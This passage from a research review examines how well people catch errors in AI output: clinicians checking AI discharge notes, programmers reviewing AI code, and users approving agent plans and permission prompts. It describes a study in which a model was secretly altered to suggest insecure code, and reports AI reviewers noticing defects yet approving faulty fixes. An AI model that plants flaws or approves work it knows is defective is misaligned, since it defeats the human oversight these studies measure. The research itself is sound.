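| Faulty drafts each doctor missed, on average | Two thirds |
| Faulty drafts sent entirely unedited | 35% to 45% |
| Doctors who fixed all four | 1 of 20 |
| Doctors who called the drafts trustworthy | 90% |
| Doctors who called the drafts safe to use | 75% |
| Doctors who called the drafts accurate | 70% |

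Failing to edit explains only some of the missed errors. Doctors edited 55% to 65% of the faulty drafts but fixed the error in only about a third of all faulty drafts. So roughly 40% to 50% of the faulty drafts they edited still contained the error when they sent them.

The catch rate varied little between the four drafts, from 25% to 35%. If omissions were much harder to catch than false statements, the gap should have been wider, though four drafts are too few to rule out a difference.

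Most of the doctors thought well of the drafts but did poorly at catching the errors in them. Eighteen of the 20 called the drafts trustworthy but only 14 called them accurate, so at least four trusted the drafts without calling them accurate. Those doctors may have meant that the drafts were a good starting point. Almost all the doctors trusted the drafts and almost all missed something, so it is hard to tell whether trust caused the misses.

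With so few doctors, the catch rates are imprecise. If 7 of 20 doctors catch an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be from 18% to 57%. Doctors in a simulation also know that no patient will come to harm, which could make them less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and frequent errors should make people more suspicious. The simulation had no group that could only approve or refuse the drafts, and none that wrote replies unaided. It therefore shows that most of these errors got through even though doctors could edit the drafts, but not whether the ability to edit stopped some others.

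### False additions and wrong abbreviations

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint released in October 2026, reports a trial with real patients in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Staff prepared discharge documents from standard templates for one group and from drafts by an open-weight language model, running on the hospital's own computers, for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The researchers planted no errors and counted those the model made.

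| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Removed by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Additions that the patient's record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviations expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left nearly three quarters of the wrong expansions uncorrected. A manager who saw only the edit log would have concluded that they were checking the drafts.

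A doctor who treated the child an hour ago should be surprised by an unsupported addition, such as a procedure that nobody performed, because she has no memory of it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is less noticeable because she expects a medical term there. For example, "RA" can mean room air, right atrium or rheumatoid arthritis, and a doctor who knows which one she meant may not read the words closely. Writers may miss errors when proofreading their own essays for a similar reason, but the trial did not test this explanation.

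The doctors may also have noticed some wrong expansions and decided that they didn't matter. The assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. If the doctors chose to leave harmless errors uncorrected, that would partly explain the low catch rate, and they might have caught more of the dangerous ones.

Yesil gives no catch rate for omissions, so we can't tell from these figures whether doctors miss omissions more often than false statements. The randomized comparison was between AI drafts and templates, not between ways of reviewing a draft, so it doesn't answer the question about editing control either. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups.

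### Staying close to the draft

People who start from someone else's answer tend to end up near it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) could measure this effect because each doctor wrote about the same patients twice. Six emergency doctors in Seoul first wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI drafts. After a one-hour break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

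The edited notes overlapped more in wording with the AI draft (0.83) than with the doctor's own earlier note (0.69), on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). For one of the six doctors, the edited notes were slightly closer to the doctor's own earlier notes (0.59) than to the AI drafts (0.54), but that difference could be due to chance.

The edited notes stay close to the AI drafts partly because doctors leave alone the sentences they are content with. This does harm only if the draft is worse than what the doctor would have written. Three other emergency doctors rated all the notes without knowing how they were produced, and mostly preferred the AI drafts to the notes the doctors wrote themselves.

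| Average rating out of 5 | Doctor's own note | AI draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and correct. The raters agreed with one another least about correctness. When the researchers used only the first set of ratings for each case, to prevent raters from recognising drafts they had already seen, only the gain in conciseness was still significant. The evidence that editing made the drafts less complete or correct is therefore weak, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate.

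The doctors spent a median of 32 seconds on an edited note, compared with 69.5 seconds on one they wrote themselves. They had worked through every case shortly before, which should have made errors easier to notice than on a normal shift. The researchers found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result is consistent with the paediatric trial, where doctors removed most of the unsupported additions.

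Doctors also readily approve good drafts. In an Imperial College London study of 1,294 hospital stays, doctors who did not know which summaries were AI-generated approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. That is a reason to start from the AI's version, but it doesn't show how often the doctors would have noticed a serious error.

### Edits to wording and edits to facts

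Doctors who spend their effort on tone could make many edits and still miss many errors. Guo and colleagues looked for this in notes from ambient scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the note from it. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), they classified 713 edits that 73 clinicians at a Californian health system made to 200 notes. An edit could belong to several categories.

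| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Lay or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Tone was therefore a minor concern, at least in visit notes. But the categories record what an edit was about, not whether it corrected an error. Changing a dose of "one pump" to "500 mg" counts as a medication edit whether the draft was wrong or only vague. The researchers did not check whether the final notes were correct, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show which errors clinicians missed.

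Style and substance are also hard to separate. Guo and colleagues count a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as a style edit, but it turns an established cause into a suspected one, which may lead the next doctor to choose a different treatment. They class abbreviations as terminology, yet most of the surviving errors in the paediatric trial were in abbreviations.

Edits for style can also remove information. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described cutting repetition and unimportant detail, and rewriting informal passages because a note "shouldn't read like a transcript". Cutting a wordy sentence may remove the only mention of a symptom. This kind of trimming may have caused the small fall in completeness among the edited notes in Seoul.

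As with the translators, the amount of editing is a poor guide to how many errors were caught. It also varied widely between doctors. Among 960 AI-drafted notes in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual doctors' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Routine corrections can also take time away from harder ones. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long doctors spent on AI-drafted messages. Messages that involved clinical interpretation took the longest individually, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total. Scheduling edits concern facts that matter to patients, such as appointment dates, but a clinic could probably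 fill in the dates automatically and leave its doctors more time for clinical questions.

### What the draft leaves out

A doctor who doubts a false statement in an AI draft can select it and delete it. An omission leaves no text to select, so she has to know what should be there, from memory or from the patient's record, and notice that it's missing. In *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify for this reason.

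They also report that AI scribes invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That makes about six serious inventions per thousand note sentences and about six serious omissions per thousand transcript sentences. A doctor who caught every invention but no omissions would therefore miss roughly half of the serious errors, and probably more, since a conversation usually has more sentences than the note about it.

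Drafted replies can have the same weakness. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 messages between patients and their primary care doctors and found that AI drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. If a patient writes about headaches and the draft recommends rest and fluids, every sentence may be reasonable, but the doctor has to think of asking about the patient's eyesight herself.

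Doctors may not miss omissions more often than false statements, despite what the argument suggests. The simulation by Biro and colleagues gives no sign of a large difference. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts and looked for the same items in the notes the doctors had written by hand. In 21 of 36 cases, the doctor had also left the item out, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. In the other 15, the doctor had thought the item worth writing down earlier the same day. Checking whether these doctors restored the item when they edited the draft would have been a good test of anchoring, but the researchers checked the edited notes only for the invented splint and dressing.

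About 31% of the word-level changes by doctors that Guo and colleagues counted were insertions, including a previous visit to a specialist and the fact that a patient lived with a spouse. These doctors had been at the visit, so they could compare the note with their own memory of it. A doctor replying to a patient she last saw a year ago has to open the record instead.

A checklist could replace some of that memory. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that the tools most often left out normal findings, symptoms that patients had reported, and patients' social and psychological circumstances. It suggests that doctors concentrate on these when reviewing a note. Guo and colleagues instead recommend a routine that covers drug names and doses, details of tests, patients' identities and how certain a diagnosis is. Most of those checks start from something already in the draft, so they would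 catch a wrong dose more reliably than a missing drug.

The best checklist questions may also differ between parts of a document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that summaries written by GPT-4 and an earlier model had invented details and inaccuracies mainly in the plan for the patient's care, and omissions mainly in the history and physical examination. Newer models may make errors in other places, so a hospital would have to audit its own drafts before writing a checklist.

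None of these proposals includes a measurement of its effect on the catch rate. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has the treating doctor fill in a form for every AI-generated discharge document, with entries for missing instructions, side-effect warnings and follow-up appointments. But the study is observational, and the form lists only the errors the doctor detects. Researchers could test whether such a form helps by deliberately leaving information out of the documents and giving the form to a random half of the doctors.

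Showing the patient's record beside the draft is another option, though probably not enough by itself. The professional translators could see the source text and still missed more than half of the planted errors when they had no highlights. A more demanding design would compare the record with the draft and list whatever the draft doesn't mention, such as a penicillin allergy. The doctor could then click on each omission to add or dismiss it. O'Kane and colleagues include automatic flagging of likely omissions among the features that scribes may gain. Such a list could contain only what the software had captured, so if a patient mentioned the allergy aloud and the microphone missed it, the allergy would be absent from the record, the draft and the list.

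## Programmers reviewing and editing AI-written code

A programmer may have several kinds of control over an AI's work in a single afternoon. A completion tool suggests the next few words or lines as she types, and she accepts them with one key or ignores them. She can then edit the accepted code like her own. If an AI agent changes several files at once, her editor may show each changed block beside the old lines and let her keep or undo the blocks one at a time. Finally, a colleague reviews the whole change before it joins the shared program. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that the colleague can approve, comment on or send back. The colleague usually asks for corrections instead of making them. Across these stages, the amount of code reviewed at once grows from a few words to hundreds of lines.

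Programmers can check code by running it, which isn't possible with a report or a letter to a patient. If a function is supposed to turn 7000000 into "7,000,000", the programmer can run it and look at the result. A unit test automates this by giving one part of a program an input and comparing the output with the right answer. Tests can expose errors that a reader would miss, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

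### Highlighting code that needs editing

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but they are still useful for studying how people check code.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to fix three short, faulty programs written by an early model. Each programmer worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on code to which the model had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on code that was likely to need editing. To identify code likely to need editing, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand and marked whatever at least four of them had changed. All 30 participants could edit any of the code and run unit tests, and they had up to ten minutes per program.

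| Average per program | No highlights | Improbable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Improbable code is often correct. When a model names a variable, for example, many names would work, so each one is improbable. In one program, highlights of improbable code marked correct words such as "if" and "return" but missed the actual error. In the translation experiment, highlights based on a model's uncertainty at least covered the planted errors.

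The highlights based on other people's edits directed programmers' attention. Programmers changed 65% of the highlighted pieces of code, compared with 47% of the same pieces when nothing was highlighted. They also added fewer characters, which suggests their edits were better targeted. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, and they partly reflect who finished in time.

One program added an unwanted zero to every answer. Deleting the zero made it pass all the tests, but it still failed in one case they did not cover. Three of the nine people with the more useful highlights submitted the program with the remaining fault, as did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. The highlights could hardly have helped, since they came from people who had used unit tests to check their own corrections. They were also a best case, because a real tool can't usually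 learn from six people who have already fixed the same code.

### Insecure code that works

Many security flaws have no effect in ordinary use, so code can give the right result when a programmer runs it and still have a serious flaw. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) studied 47 people, most of them students, who wrote code for security-related tasks. Some were randomly assigned an AI assistant, and everyone could search the web and edit their code freely.

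| Secure answers | With AI (33 people) | Without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in the programming language C, showed no clear difference. Across all five tasks, the effect of AI narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers controlled for experience and training (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes another experiment with C, in which people with AI introduced only 10% more security bugs than those without it. The evidence that these assistants made code less secure is therefore suggestive but not strong.

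In every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the AI most tended to do worst. In the file task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI to produce secure code at 4.0, while people with secure answers rated theirs at 1.5.

Heavy editing did not ensure that an answer was secure. Of the secure answers from people with AI, 87% differed substantially from anything the AI had suggested, but the insecure answers also ranged from lightly to heavily edited. People who already knew about a danger probably made the edits that mattered. One participant without that knowledge received insecure code for signing messages, added a missing line, wrote tests and submitted the code once the tests passed. This person was clearly engaged, but neither the edit nor the tests concerned security.

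### When the AI suggests flaws on purpose

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of how people handle sabotage. The researchers altered an AI model to suggest insecure code for three tasks, and did not tell the 30 professional programmers who took part. Ten used the model through a completion tool, which continued the code they were typing. Ten used a chat-style tool, which wrote code from a description in English, and the rest had no AI. The researchers checked for four planted flaws across the tasks.

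| | Took the planted flaw: completion | Took the planted flaw: chat | Insecure in the end: completion | Insecure in the end: chat | Insecure in the end: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 40% | 90% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 11% |
| Database open to attack | 30% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Operating system open to attack | 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 20% |

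Programmers using the chat tool accepted 33 of the 40 planted flaws into their code, although they could have edited every character. They typically gave the tool a short description, skimmed the result and checked that it worked.

Those with the completion tool accepted planted flaws in only 13 of their 40 results, and another 11 were insecure for unrelated reasons. However, most of these programmers began by searching the web. When they pasted in a complete example, the tool made no suggestion, so they had no planted flaw to catch. Others copied code by hand from a web page and ignored the tool because they already knew what they wanted to type. The experiment therefore compared where people got their first draft, and it provides little evidence of how well they reviewed small suggestions.

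One programmer's experience supports the idea that people check better when their expectations come from somewhere other than the draft. She was in the chat group and said that starting with the tool made its solution seem like the only one. She did the operating-system task without the tool and wrote secure code.

Programmers sometimes avoided a flaw without noticing it. Another programmer in the chat group rejected the tool's code for two tasks because he wasn't sure it would work, not because he thought it was insecure. Editing could also introduce a flaw. A programmer using the completion tool had chosen a secure encryption method, but while fixing an unrelated error, he accepted the tool's suggestion of an insecure one.

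Eight of the 20 people with AI were security specialists, and they did no better than the others. None of them used a safe encryption key, compared with two of the 12 non-specialists. Most knew about the dangers but said they had concentrated on making the code work in the time available. The groups were too small to show that expertise doesn't help, and some specialists were unfamiliar with encryption.

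Reviewers might catch less real sabotage than this experiment suggests, because the flaws were well-known types and a capable AI might introduce something less familiar. But the programmers were trying to finish a task and did not know that security was being studied, so a reviewer whose job was to look for security problems might catch more.

### What reviewers look at

More recent studies have examined people reviewing code submitted by another person or an AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but labels falsely marked some passages as AI-generated and showed the prompt supposedly used. Each passage was labeled for some reviewers and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

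Reviewers looked longer at labelled code. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, though it made little difference for very short passages. Many said they read the labelled code more thoroughly. However, the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change, which the researchers interpret as equally detailed scanning.

Looking longer might still help. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. Their own experiment can't show whether looking longer helps, because they planted faults but did not count how many people found them.

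The labels may have helped in a different way. Fourteen reviewers used the request to the AI, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check that the AI had done what it was asked. Reviewers can compare the code with the request, as they would compare a figure in a report with its source table, but they can't use it to find a requirement that its writer forgot to mention.

Reviewers' habits may also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed several. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines. Over the same period, approval rates for human pull requests in the same projects fell, and the typical AI pull request did not get smaller.

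The paper interprets this as habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely at something they see often. Habituation would raise their threshold for responding to a problem. Approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which makes it less likely that the agents had simply improved. But nobody knew which pull requests were faulty, so the reviewers may have correctly learned that more of them were acceptable.

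Studies of review tools often measure preferences rather than whether reviewers catch errors. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at one company try two AI assistants. One summarised the change and listed possible concerns before the developer began, while the other only answered questions. The developers generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers designed the second partly because earlier work suggested that reviewers can miss problems elsewhere when a tool highlights certain lines, but they did not measure whether this happened.

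Few studies have measured how often people catch errors when reviewing AI-written code changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among these reviewers, and of what kinds of evidence help them.

### Reviewing a change whole or in parts

The most direct test of how changes should be divided for review used code written by people. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small computer game. The changes gave an enemy a new behaviour and reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and half received a separate pull request for each. The researchers had planted three faults, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

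| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more faults, but it did reduce false alarms, the only statistically significant difference in the table. Perhaps the separate changes were easier to understand, so reviewers were less likely to mistake sound code for a fault. Reviewers of the split change also suggested more improvements, which looks like greater engagement. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, in either direction, on the share of faults found.

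Each pull request in this experiment was also a complete piece of work with its own purpose. A code editor that requires a decision on every changed block divides the work by the location of the changes, and one purpose may be spread over a dozen blocks. The results may not apply to such small units.

There is a reasonable argument for reviewing code in small units. Di Biase and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers perform better on small changes than on long, complicated ones. Someone who has to decide on each block separately is also less likely to skip one. But as with edits to a document, a fault may lie only in how two blocks work together.

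Suppose the town from the water report has a website where residents enter their meter readings. The program calls a helper function, a small piece of code that removes stray spaces, then checks that the reading isn't negative and saves it. An AI tidies the program with two changes. The first moves the check for negative numbers into the helper, so that everything that prepares a reading is in one place. The second stops calling the helper, because the web page now removes spaces itself.

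| Changes accepted | Does the program refuse a reading of −5? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes |
| Only the first | Yes, in the helper |
| Only the second | Yes, in the original place |
| Both | No |

Each change is reasonable alone, and the fault is unintentional. In the first block, a reviewer sees that the check has moved but still exists. In the second, she sees that the program drops a step it no longer seems to need. Rejecting either change would prevent the fault, but she has no reason to reject one unless she connects the two. With 20 changed blocks, 190 pairs might affect each other, so she can't compare them all.

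She could instead trace one reading through the finished program, from the web page to the database. That is easier when she can see the whole change, though she might still follow the wrong path. Editing control would help her only after she had found the problem.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people catch more deliberate flaws when they review the same AI-written change in parts rather than whole. Di Biase and colleagues varied how changes were divided for review, but used human-written code with ordinary faults. Oh and colleagues used deliberate flaws, but compared writing tools rather than ways of dividing a change.

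### Running code as a check

A test that enters −5 on the web page and checks that the program refuses it could catch the fault in the meter program, even if nobody noticed how the two changes interact. But the test has to run with both changes in place, since the program passes with either one alone. It also has to start from the web page. A test that called the helper directly would pass, because the helper still refuses negative numbers even though nothing uses it any more. Testing small units separately can have the same weakness as reviewing them separately.

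Zietsman (2026) describes the same danger when an AI reorganises code to make it tidier or faster, because the AI may remove a check that looks like clutter. As a safeguard, the paper recommends executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests.

In one of Zietsman's experiments, four AI reviewers each examined five functions five times. Every function broke a rule from a specialised field, such as how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The specifications caught all five faults, while the AI reviewers caught the fault in 57 of 100 reviews. The specifications' perfect score is unsurprising, because they targeted faults their author already knew about.

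Ordinary tests do much less well. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counted 14,446 AI-written fixes that had passed a widely used benchmark's tests. A stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 of them, or about 19%. Some of the stronger tests may have been too strict, but a reviewer who relied on the original tests would have had no warning about any of the rejected fixes.

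The aircraft example suggests a reason to write tests even when reviewers are good at reading code. The function had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and one of the AI reviewers said in all five reviews that the swapped times were the official rule. Nothing in the code showed otherwise. Someone writing a test has to decide what the right answer is, which may mean looking it up. The ability to add tests is therefore a useful form of editing control, because writing one makes the reviewer compare the code with something outside it. But if she copies the expected answer from the program's own output, the test only confirms what the program already does.

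### Noticing a defect and approving it anyway

Shen and colleagues found that AI models reviewing code often noticed a fault and still accepted the code. Three Claude models each reviewed 90 AI-written fixes at three levels of effort and had to accept or reject each one. The researchers classified 55 of the fixes as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests, which gave 495 reviews of wrong fixes.

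| What the review mentioned | Rejected the fix | Accepted the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The defect | 146 | 111 |
| Part of the defect | 23 | 64 |
| Neither | 36 | 115 |

The models rejected the wrong fix in 41% of these reviews and described its defect in 52%, but did both in only 29%. The catch rate therefore depends on whether it is based on decisions or comments. The models accepted many wrong fixes and rejected correct ones in only 9% of reviews, which suggests a high threshold for rejecting a fix.

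Some of the acceptances may have been justified, because the models were told to reject a fix only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. AI models made that judgement and also sorted the reviews into the categories above, and no person checked the sorting.

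These results are about AI reviewers, but people can fail in the same way. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, one programmer with the chat tool tried to replace the fixed encryption key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and went back to the tool's insecure key. Similarly, some security specialists knew about the dangers but concentrated on making the code work. All of them could edit the code, so a lack of control did not stop them from fixing it.

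Reviewers who miss a defect need better evidence, such as a test or the original requirement, while those who notice one but can't repair it need an easy way to stop the change. An editor that offers only "accept" or "write a correction" may push this second group towards accepting, as the extra typing did for the people who checked emissions figures. A third button could hold the change until a colleague has looked at it. An experiment to test whether that helps would have to record what reviewers noticed as well as what they approved.

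## Editing an AI agent's plan and approving its steps

An AI agent works in steps, such as searching the web, changing files and sending messages, so the person in charge can choose when to check its work as well as how. If the employee asks an agent to update the water report and email it to the town council, she has at least four chances to step in.

| Intervention | What she can do | An error she could stop | An error she could not stop this way |
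|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Add, remove or rewrite steps | The plan uses an outdated source table | The agent later copies 4.3 as 4.8 |
| Approving each action | Allow or refuse it, and sometimes change it | The email has the wrong recipient | The agent never proposes a necessary step |
| Interrupting | Stop or redirect the agent | The agent starts deleting old reports | The agent finishes before she reacts |
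| Reviewing the result | Correct the report | The report says 4.8 | The agent has already sent the email |

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers controlled agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of the software practitioners who answered a survey said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

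Some products combine approval with editing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon service for building agents that can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so the person can change an action's details before it runs. But more control at one point doesn't make up for a lack of it at another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a general plan can't reveal a wrong detail in a later action, and that someone who sees every action may overlook the one that matters among hundreds.

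### Plans that looked right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested users' control over an agent's plan separately from their control over its actions. In the study, 248 online participants worked with the agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the agent's plan, while the others had to use it as written. As the agent carried out the plan, some participants in each half could approve each action, give feedback on it or replace it with one of their own. The plans for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) had flaws, while those for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct.

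| Tasks with the right outcome | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Across all six tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The averages hide effects in opposite directions, though.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants with control over the plan could fix the problem by splitting the step. Nearly nine in ten of them still got the wrong outcome. People who controlled only the actions never succeeded, because they could change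 what the agent proposed but could not add a missing step.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Control over the agent's actions helped, unlike control over the plan, but more than three quarters of the people who could have replaced the itinerary still got the wrong outcome.

The alarm task went well when people left the agent's plan alone. People who could edit the plan made it worse on average, and fewer of them got the right alarms.

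He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The people who could not edit all saw the same plans. On average, about 13% of them distrusted the flawed plans (the catch rate) and about 13% distrusted the correct ones (the false alarm rate), so their answers barely distinguished the two. The flaws were hard to see because the plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, and some of the flaws were technical. Giving people control over the plan did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the quality of the final plan.

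People who could edit plans were engaged, with 104 of the 121 changing at least one and the group using the delete button 394 times. Compared with people who could not edit, they found the work more demanding and frustrating and were less confident in the plans. That goes against the prediction that editing control makes reviewers overconfident. Perhaps trying to improve a plan made people aware of how little they understood about what the agent would do with it. One participant called the planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

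The results may make editing look slightly better than it was. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, and only people who could edit could produce that many.

### Editing the assumptions in a data analysis

Data analysts should be better able to check an AI's steps, because they know what the steps mean. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested this in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) with 18 participants who regularly analysed data in Python. Each participant used three tools, with two tasks per tool.

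The first tool was a chatbot, which people could correct only by sending another message. The other two listed the AI's assumptions about the data and let people edit those assumptions, the planned steps and the code. One covered the whole analysis at once, and the other went through it one step at a time.

The researchers chose tasks that the AI had failed in all ten trial runs with each tool. In one task, the user asked for the five highest-rated products by Nivea, and the AI overlooked some of the company's sub-brands. Participants had to say when they thought the answer was correct. If it wasn't, the experimenter gave them a hint.

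People said they felt more in control with the two editable tools, and found it easier to check the AI's work and to step in when it went wrong. But in 36 attempts with each tool, they still declared success too early 10 times with the whole-plan tool, 8 times with the step-by-step one and 13 times with the chatbot. These differences could be due to chance, although a study of 18 people could easily miss a real improvement of this size. Participants were no faster with the editable tools and left slightly more tasks unfinished. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much control people felt, and that actual control still needs measuring.

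The participants' comments suggest why the effect on errors might be small. One participant questioned assumptions that they could edit but tended to "just go with" the chatbot's assumptions, which they could not edit. Another felt less need to check the final result after inspecting each step. Editing an early step also made the AI regenerate everything after it and discard later corrections, so some participants avoided going back to fix early mistakes.

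### Showing the same reasoning differently

The editable tools also displayed the analysis differently from the chatbot, so either the editing or the display could have caused any benefit. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested different displays without editing in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025). They randomly assigned 125 university students to see an AI's solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

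| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better with all three interactive displays than with plain text. They could move back and forth through the steps but could not change anything, so the gain came from the display. It is unclear which part of the display mattered, because the interactive versions also kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. Any of these would make it easier to compare a step with the original problem.

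The verdicts are a poor measure of sensitivity because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The wrong step is harder to locate by luck, and the displays made a larger difference on that task. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

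### What a 97% approval rate means

Most people who use agents control them in a simpler way, by answering prompts that ask permission for the next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. Airline pilots working under management by consent had a similar task, though with far fewer requests.

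According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. These rates don't show that people check plans more carefully than actions. If 97% of the actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and let nearly every harmful action through. People may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that they found an error.

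Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in a day and one of the actions is harmful. A reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising the danger if they read the harmful prompt, and a 2% chance of mistakenly refusing each harmless prompt they read. Reading each prompt takes 15 seconds. One reviewer reads every prompt. A second reads 20 at random and approves the rest unread. A third reads the 20 that a program picks as the riskiest, which have a 90% chance of including the harmful one.

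| | Reads all 200 | Reads a random 20 | Reads the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the harmful action | 80% | 8% | 72% |
| Harmless actions refused, on average | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Overall approval rate | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
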